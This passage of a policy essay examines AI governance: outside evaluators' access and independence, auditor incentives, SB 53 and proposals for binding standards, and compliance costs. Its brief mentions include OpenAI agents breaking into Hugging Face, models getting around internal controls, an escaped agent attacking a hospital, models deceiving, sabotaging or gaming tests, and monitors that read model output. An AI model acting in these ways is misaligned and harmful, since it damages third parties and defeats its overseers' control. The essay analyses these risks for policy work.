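Anthropic's arrangement has already produced results. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and much other confidential data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this modest disagreement even though it needs Anthropic's cooperation.

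METR was less free to explain its conclusions in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

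Under "no veto", Anthropic cannot suppress METR's conclusions, but it can still remove most of the reasons for them. Readers who trust METR therefore learn more than they would from Anthropic's own report, but other readers have little evidence for checking METR's judgement.

Cotra (2026) values outside evaluators, but argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", a problem that better contracts would not solve. An accountant can check a figure against an accepted rule, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standard claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. A model that does well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to do well on the test. In her view, nobody can develop safety standards while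 the evidence stays hidden behind expert judgement.

Brundage and colleagues would reply that some of the evidence has to stay confidential. Both sides can be right about different material. A company has a good case for hiding a training method that a competitor could copy, but a weaker one for hiding how often its monitors missed a planted attack, unless the figure would help an attacker. Evaluators could accept redactions of training methods and still press for figures like this.

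### Who pays and who chooses

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it free access and tokens for using their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce is also working without pay at OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

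Accenture's arrangement is different, because Anthropic pays for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source exists yet. It also says evaluators should be financially independent of the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with paying one. Accenture has its own reason to want the models to be safe, since it uses them and helps clients deploy them, but it also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic to protect.

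Independence depends on more than money. As CNA notes, both companies choose who evaluates them. OpenAI also has to approve the individual Transluce employees who enter its offices, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Developers need this power to keep out spies, but they could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also recommend that evaluators disclose financial ties, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between evaluators and developers in either direction.

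### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence on this problem. Gujarat required certain factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied 473 of these factories over two years. They left 240 under the existing system and randomly placed the other 233 under new rules:

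- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in the air), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

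The study shows that an audit requirement can produce years of false assurance when companies hire their own auditors. It does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors, because the researchers changed several things at once. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. They are also the hardest part to copy in AI, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is scheming, whereas a technician can check a chimney reading with a second instrument.

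The experiment gives clear reason to worry about commercial auditors such as Accenture. It applies less to METR and Transluce, which take no fee from the companies but still depend on them for access. Assigning auditors at random would also address that dependence, because an evaluator would no longer need to please a company to be invited back.

### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, raises a practical objection, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They have to read risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, and design their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach and miss those elsewhere. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside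 large banks, but Krell points out that bank examinations have whole teams, rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. Bank examiners also work for the regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

A rough calculation supports him. Six people who each work 1,600 hours a year have 9,600 hours between them. If they did nothing but read agent transcripts at ten minutes each, they would finish 57,600, less than 6% of a million. Pre-release testing covers even less, because it misses what happens during training and internal use.

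However, evaluators can be useful without reading everything. In the earlier example, the AI review tool cut a million transcripts to about 1,009, which six people could read in under a week. Evaluators can also concentrate on one question, as METR did with automated research at Anthropic and as Apollo plans to do with subversion at OpenAI. Conversations with employees help them choose where to look. This is another reason restrictions on those conversations matter, since a small team would otherwise have to guess which areas to examine.

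The reply works for specific findings. If six people find that a developer's monitoring failed, that finding stands however much they left unread. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence and does not show that the whole company is sound. Krell, too, would keep the arrangement, but as a pilot, and would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

### What the law requires of auditors

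Most inside access for auditors and evaluators is still voluntary. Illinois's annual audits do not start until 2028, and California's law provides for a registry of AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

Gujarat required audits long before it had honest ones, so lawmakers also need to decide who appoints the auditor, who pays and who checks the work. California's registry could help if a public body assigned auditors from it and paid them from a fund that all large developers supported. If developers choose their own auditors from the registry, it may screen out incompetent auditors but not those who defer to the developer.

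Brundage and colleagues would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It could also repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat, at least for tests where two evaluators should get the same answer.

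## The case for binding safety standards

An auditor can confirm that a developer kept its promises, but SB 53 lets the developer decide what to promise. Suppose a large developer tests a new model and finds that it gives amateurs real help with making a pathogen. The company's safety framework commits it to having senior managers review such findings, so they meet, and an auditor accurately records the meeting. The company publishes the test result and releases the model on the same day. Nobody has lied or broken the act. A court might later hold the company liable if someone used the model to kill people, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to stop the release.

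People who want binding standards think this is the main flaw in disclosure laws. Better monitoring would not fix it, because everyone in the example already knows about the danger.

### What SB 53 would lack as a national law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made this argument in November 2025, when Congress was considering a national AI law. ARI called SB 53 a good first step but pointed out that the act does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. On ARI's reading, a company could lawfully publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company can also replace a strict commitment with a weaker one.

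ARI also objected that a federal copy of SB 53 would be hard to update. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct its mistakes, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree. ARI therefore wanted to give a federal agency the power to change which developers the law covers and what they must report. It also wanted to give federal experts legal authority to act when a catastrophe looks imminent.

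Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it would make a good national standard, Broadband Breakfast reported in February 2026. He was comparing it with the situation at the time, when the federal government had passed no such law and was discouraging states from passing their own. ARI was comparing it with a law that Congress might pass once and then leave alone for a decade, and SB 53 looks weak in that comparison. The two positions are therefore less opposed than they sound.

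Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, published in January 2026, grades the act (SB 53) against ten principles for governing AI. The act meets three of them partially (security, transparency and cooperation), five only vaguely, and two not at all. Some of the low marks have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as the mark for ignoring intellectual property in training data. Others support ARI's case, because the act does not ban releasing a dangerous model, require developers to be able to shut one down, or create a dedicated regulator. The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". This is a little unfair, since large developers must also publish test results and follow their frameworks, but developers still choose what to commit to in those frameworks.

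### Why accountants' clients do not write the accounting rules

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares frontier AI with financial auditing. The article comes from the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and claims to have found several companies evading, ignoring or rewriting their own rules. In the United States, a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting standards that auditors apply to listed companies, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. If each company could instead define "profit" for itself, an auditor could truthfully certify almost any set of accounts.

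Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules for AI, but does not think the companies should either. As an alternative, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments define the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praising SB 53 for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". That is compatible with his and Hadfield's proposal, which would keep the technical detail out of the statute.

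The accounting comparison is persuasive about who should write the rules, but less so about whether anyone could write good ones today. Accountants argue about how to value a factory, but they agree to measure its value in money. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape human control.

Gallagher also argues that a company that stops work on a dangerous model puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, and its chief scientist said it could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Telling the public about a danger does not reduce the disadvantage of being the only company that stops, whereas a common standard would make every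 covered company stop at the same point. An American standard would reduce the competitive pressure but not remove it, because it would not bind Chinese developers.

### ARI's blueprint

In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed an alternative with three parts, which ARI calls standards, assurance and transparency. The proposal would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

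Each developer would publish a framework covering five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, it would describe its tests, the results that would require it to act, and when it would notify the government. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle, using companies' published practice, government analysis, outside research and the findings of its own examiners. These standards could be stricter than industry practice. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or release would stop until they settled the dispute.

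Government examiners would ask whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms, paid from a fund the regulator runs, might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself. This separation addresses Gallagher's worry about auditors who faithfully check a company against empty promises.

The transparency part is mostly about companies using AI to automate their own research, which ARI thinks could advance faster than any schedule for revising standards. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter, such as the share of computing they devote to autonomous research and the share of that research's output that people check. They would report any major change within four business days.

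The government could also order a developer to stop immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, the scheme would at least give companies a written rule and review by a judge. It would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

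ARI's rule that standards may never fall seems risky when the science is this young. The regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink, and it would need a reliable way to measure that margin to show this. If an early standard relied on a poor test, the regulator might struggle to prove that dropping the test was safe.

### What OpenAI asked California to add

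On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request, which OpenAI's global affairs team posted on LinkedIn. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would also require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around their own internal controls.

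Both requests go beyond disclosure because they would require a developer to act on the risk, and they would apply before release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the Hugging Face attack triggered no duty under SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The request was still narrow, since the monitoring duty covered break-ins at other organisations but not, for example, a model's ability to help design a weapon.

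OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The best public evidence is a letter to Governor Newsom from OpenAI's head of global affairs. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state rules once it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and was working with the federal government on evaluations, so under this proposal California's requirements would have added almost nothing to what it had agreed to elsewhere.

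The letter does not mention SB 53, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* calls OpenAI's later request a change of emphasis, not the withdrawal of formal opposition. This describes the letter fairly, but Quiroz-Gutierrez's report and the letter's practical effect both suggest that OpenAI did not want the duties it now supports.

OpenAI has its own reasons for wanting the change. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the company was already paying for stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors. But a rule that benefits OpenAI can also be a good idea. OpenAI had just seen a failure in its own systems that a disclosure law did nothing to prevent, and it responded by asking for a legal duty to prevent such failures.

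### Standards that nobody can yet measure

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had argued for transparency alongside Kokotajlo, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength. Gallagher reports his view that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. If a law required a test that models had learned to recognise, companies would keep paying for it and the public would be reassured by a meaningless pass. Ball now has a stake in the question because he works at OpenAI, where his job covers policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

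The lack of measurement methods is a more basic obstacle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews line by line the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June. The blueprint would require evaluations for loss of control and for progress toward recursive self-improvement. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure either, and that even cyber and weapons risks lack agreed tests. If a law required a company to keep loss-of-control risk below some limit, and two competent laboratories tested the same model and got different answers, a court would have no basis for deciding whether the company complied.

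Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and according to Khan, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's blueprint most ready to build, because companies' existing reports, SB 53 and the EU code already provide templates.

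Khan does not conclude that disclosure is enough, though. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. For catastrophic risks, Khan calls this the weakest point in the design, since neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. A week after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic, which had warned against rigid government standards in 2025, proposed a much stronger federal role. The table compares what would happen under each approach if an evaluation found a serious danger.

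| Approach | Who decides whether the safeguards are adequate | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Penalise a breach of the act or of the developer's own framework, but not stop a release |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | The developer, after CAISI's recommendations | Make the developer publish the findings and its response |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026, as Khan describes it | The government, through tests modelled on aviation safety | Block or reverse a release that fails |
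| ARI's blueprint, August 2026 | A federal regulator, against minimum standards | Impose penalties, or order a halt subject to court review |

Defenders of SB 53, including Ziosi and colleagues, reply that disclosure will supply the evidence for the missing standards. Regulators could eventually adopt the published tests that survive outside criticism. Ball suggested a second route after the veto of SB 1047, telling a Lawfare podcast that publishing safety plans would help clarify what "reasonable care" means. If four of five developers check for sabotage before using a model internally and the fifth does not, a court has some evidence that the fifth was careless, even if no regulator has written a rule.

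Both routes depend on comparable reports. If one company tests its model with the safeguards on and another with them off, readers learn little about which model is more dangerous. Khan wants a fixed list of what each report must contain, a regular schedule, and someone to settle disputes about redactions. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish. The disclosure route therefore needs standards from the start, at least for the reports. ARI's route also begins with disclosure, because its regulator would set the first minimum standards after developers had filed their frameworks.

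### A rough standard now or a good one later

The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing and whether an early mistake would be easy to correct. In September 2026, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned and argued that waiting too long was now the greater risk (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Supporters of early standards fear that a disaster will come first, or that standards will keep being postponed as each new generation of models makes the last generation's tests obsolete. Ball's side sees the same rapid change as a reason to wait, since a rule written today would also soon be obsolete, and companies and officials might go on relying on it.

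Whether to adopt a rough safety standard now depends mostly on how likely it is to delay a better one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a good standard would take three years to develop and would then prevent 60% of the risk that remains under a disclosure law, while a rough standard could start today and prevent 20%. Over those three years, the rough standard would prevent the equivalent of 0.6 years of risk. But it might also delay the good standard by five years, because legislators think they have dealt with the problem. The public would then lose the extra 40% of protection for five years, which is equivalent to two years of risk. With these numbers, starting today is better only if the chance of such a delay is below 30%.

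The size of the yearly risk does not affect this answer, provided it stays constant. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could therefore still prefer to wait if they expected a bad rule to last. The example leaves out the cost of complying with the rules and assumes that the good standard would arrive in three years. If waiting produces no standard, the rough one is clearly better.

Delay is likely if Congress puts a particular test in a statute, and less likely if an agency must review its standards on a schedule and the law expires after nine years, as ARI proposes. Delay would do more harm if Congress cancelled state laws at the same time. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would be gone and the federal ones could not yet function.

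Lawmakers can adopt some rules before risk measurement improves. An inspector can check whether a developer monitors its models during training, isolates them from the internet during dangerous tests, and has a person review each alert, without knowing the probability that a model will escape. OpenAI's request to California consisted mostly of such rules. Lawmakers could also require a developer to reduce any catastrophic risk it finds in its own tests or withdraw the model. That would address ARI's central complaint without an agreed national test, but a company might then avoid looking for risks it would have to fix. Lawmakers would therefore also need to require testing, and someone outside the company would have to judge whether the tests were serious.

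## The case that disclosure duties cost too much

Some critics think disclosure laws already require too much, though supporters of binding standards think they require too little. These critics think that people who call disclosure and monitoring cheap count only the hours a company spends on reports. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and lead to constitutional lawsuits. Meeting release deadlines can take up safety researchers' time, and monitoring a model during training uses expensive computing power.

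### Paperwork and smaller companies

In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that because disclosure laws punish errors, companies have to pay people to gather the facts and check every line. This is harder for a start-up, which may have no lawyers, than for a large platform, which may have thousands. If each state requires different information, the start-up has to follow all of the rules with the same few people. Perault expects this to leave the market with fewer, larger companies.

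Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it gains when their costs are low. But the basic point is sound, because a 300-hour report takes up a far larger share of staff time at a ten-person company than at a large one.

SB 53, however, exempts nearly all start-ups. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about a draft of the bill, cites an expert estimate that a training run large enough for the bill to cover would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. A company that spends this much but has revenue of $500 million or less still doesn't need a safety framework. Its basic report covers items such as the model's release date and languages, which also appear on the fact sheet Perault proposes as an alternative to heavier disclosure.

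Perault's objection applies better to another California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. According to the legal site Mondaq, the law seems to cover companies that materially modify someone else's model as well as those that build large ones. Perault would exempt companies that only adapt a model, because they may not know how the original developer trained it.

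### What the reports cost

The closest official estimate is for a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, according to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*. It expected at most 15 companies to report, or about 333 hours each.

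Industry groups said this was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to answer as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence of what companies would spend, but official estimates can also be far off. A federal review cited by Rinehart found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

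Even the highest estimate, $815,500, is only 0.16% of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53's main duties apply. It is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a trend that would take large developers past that price by 2027. SB 53 requires more than a quarterly survey, because large developers must also write a framework and run a whistleblower channel. If all this cost ten times the highest estimate, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend about 1.6% of its revenue. That would be a noticeable expense for such a company, but a very small one for a company the size of OpenAI.

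*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher figure, a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could take up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate covers a broad law that was still a draft, and it makes little sense for disclosure by frontier developers, because the time needed to write a report does not rise in proportion to the cost of training the model. Seventeen per cent of a $1 billion training run is $170 million, enough to employ about 800 full-time lawyers for a year at the official wage Rinehart quotes.

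The total cost of a disclosure law depends heavily on how many companies it covers. Rinehart describes a California privacy rule that would take each business an estimated 120 hours in the first year. If it applied to all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law, it would cost $354 million. The federal AI rule's 5,000 hours would cost about $500,000 even if lawyers did all the work. AI tools that draft and file reports may reduce these costs.

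### Trade secrets and information useful to attackers

A developer may lose far more from what a report reveals than from the time spent writing it. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company says the law gives competitors a "roadmap" to its methods, according to the National Law Review. A detailed disclosure could do so, because a competitor that learned which data a developer had chosen, and how it had cleaned them, might save months of experiments.

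xAI also argues that the state would be taking its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found the company's claim too general. xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published their summaries without naming a single dataset. They listed broad categories, such as public information, data from business partners, and text written by other models.

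Training-data summaries protect companies by disclosing little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

Safety documents can also help attackers. A would-be attacker can learn where to start from a system card showing that a model refuses questions about one group of pathogens but answers questions about another. An exact description of what triggers a developer's monitoring could help a thief avoid it.

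SB 53 deals with this by letting developers redact what they publish and by keeping some reports confidential. Readers of a redacted document learn that something is missing and roughly why, but not whether it would have changed their view of the model. State officials don't routinely see the full text either. Officials do see confidential filings, but the academics and journalists who might have spotted a mistake do not. Confidential copies can also leak, although an agency can reduce the damage by collecting results but not methods. For example, it can learn that a model helped novices complete a dangerous task without learning how the developer trained the model.

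These protections limit the burden on developers, but they also leave the public with less information. METR had deep access in its work at Anthropic, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak or to silence them, and it protects companies too. A law that orders a developer to publish information about its model therefore has to pass a constitutional test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three such tests in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

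| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | Laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Laws can survive |
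| The *Zauderer* test | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | Most laws survive |

Perault argues that many AI disclosure laws would fail because they require opinions as well as facts. A model's release date is a fact, but a developer that must say whether the model might cause a disaster has to give its opinion on a contested question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has blocked state laws requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content and online services to assess risks to children. According to Perault, the court also held that the First Amendment limits mandatory reports even when only the government sees them. Confidential filing may therefore protect a company's secrets without solving the state's constitutional problem.

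xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the main test for AI so far. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but had not shown that it was likely to. xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports.

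Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Chris MacKenzie of ARI, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but that the consequences could be large. A lawsuit can also do damage before it is decided, because a court may suspend the law for months while models become more capable.

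The Ninth Circuit's ruling on two California climate laws may matter as much for SB 53 as the xAI hearing nine days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the duties to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk probably violated the First Amendment. The court saw the risk assessments as predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* notes that the vote was 2–1, and that the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports as well.

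By this reasoning, SB 53's factual duties look safest, because test results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement resemble emissions figures. A company's assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like a climate-risk report, since it concerns uncertain future events that experts dispute. California could reply that the developer is describing its own product and safety practices. That reply is weaker for models that stay inside the company, because there are no customers to inform, and these are also the models outsiders know least about.

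In the climate ruling, the court also noted that California could regulate emissions directly. If courts treated AI the same way, the state might find it easier to defend a rule requiring developers to isolate models during dangerous tests than a duty to publish their views on the danger, even though disclosure burdens companies less. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts, connect them to products where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law written this way is more likely to survive in court, but a company could then publish a worrying test score without saying whether it considered the result dangerous.

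### Reports that fall due on release day

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects to tying reports to a model's release. SB 53 does this for its public reports, and ZwillGen notes that the duty also applies to substantially modified versions of existing models. Companies are often rushed before a release, and if an unfinished report can delay it, Greenblatt expects managers to press staff to finish the report on time, whatever its quality. Safety researchers would then spend scarce time on hurried paperwork.

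He also thinks most of the risk probably comes from models used inside the company. By the time a model is released, staff have probably used it, and a thief could have stolen it. A disclosure duty that begins at release may encourage people to think unreleased models are safe. It also gives companies another reason to keep powerful models to themselves.

Greenblatt would prefer reports every quarter, or within a set period after release, such as a month. Companies would also report on an internal model if it was clearly more capable than anything they had released and staff had used it for longer than a set time. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by limiting this duty to models above a certain capability level and letting companies wait a few months before publishing. He does not want to require a report before internal use begins, because that would make the rush worse and companies would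 resist disclosing models they had not yet released.

With quarterly reports, outsiders would often have to judge a new model by the tests of an older one. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company might train in the next six months. That margin may need to be large. If cybersecurity capabilities double every five months, as Fist and colleagues estimate, a model three months newer than the tested one would be about 50% more capable at cybersecurity. Greenblatt agrees that reports should become more frequent if progress speeds up.

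He gives no figures for how much the rush worsens reports. The objection is persuasive for difficult analysis, such as an argument that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. It is less persuasive for facts the company already has, such as which tests it ran and what the model scored. A law could require those facts on release day and the analysis at the end of the quarter. Customers would have some evidence from the start, and researchers would have time to interpret it. California could build on its existing default quarterly cycle for confidential reports on internal use.

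### Monitoring during training

A report mostly describes work the company has already done, whereas monitoring systems during training adds work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened its controls on training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI complained of the cost and delay, and said that the changes took "substantial engineering work" and that the safeguards "require meaningful compute". The company also paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, until stronger controls were ready. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives no dollar figure for the changes or the pause.

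Monitoring takes computing power because the monitor is often another AI model that reads what the first one writes. As an invented example, suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing and uses 5% of that for monitoring. The monitoring would cost $50 million, about 60 times the highest paperwork estimate. If the developer also stopped all its chips for two weeks to repair a safeguard, it would waste another $38 million.

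Since OpenAI already pays for its controls, a legal duty would mostly add to the costs of competitors with weaker monitoring. Darren Kimura, who heads AI Squared, a specialist in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies. When OpenAI opposed state rules in 2025, it similarly wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

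The size of this advantage depends on which costs grow with the company. A developer that trains fewer models needs less computing to monitor them, but may need almost as much engineering to build the monitor. If that engineering cost $20 million, it would take 4% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, and 0.1% if it were $20 billion. SB 53's revenue threshold would protect early start-ups but not a company that had just crossed it. Lawmakers could reduce the disadvantage by phasing in the duty or letting companies share monitoring software.

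Exempting smaller developers altogether would spare them the expense but put other people at risk, because an agent that escapes from a small company can still break into a hospital's computers. Kimura himself says the rules might protect incumbents and still be necessary.

### Where "low-cost" is the wrong description

Writing and publishing safety documents, reporting incidents and running an internal whistleblower channel are cheap for a frontier developer. Together they would probably cost no more than one or two percent of revenue, even at the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Developers also lose few trade secrets while they can redact freely, but they would lose more if lawmakers required more public detail. The First Amendment is mainly a problem for the state, because a court could strike down the entire law.

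System monitoring during training is not low-cost, and neither are demanding safety tests that a company would not otherwise run. Embedded evaluation is low-cost with a small team like METR's, but not on the scale of Anthropic's programme with Accenture. Any duty that can delay a release or a training run may be expensive, even if the required form is short.

An expensive safeguard can still be worth having. Monitoring that costs $50 million a year would pay for itself in avoided property damage alone if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points.

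## Whether developers can comply without revealing the risk

A reporting duty is worth even a small cost only if readers can learn something about the danger from the reports. Critics of disclosure laws expect developers to game them by meeting the letter of a requirement, or improving a reported score, without making anyone safer or better informed. SB 53 leaves room for this because each developer writes, interprets, and can change the safety framework it must follow.

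Most of the accusations against particular companies come from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that published Gallagher's article. It has an interest in finding violations, so its claims need checking against the companies' documents and replies.

### Reading a promise narrowly

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI described it as the first launch it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for setting danger levels and matching safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

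OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what else OpenAI had promised to do at that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged the framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

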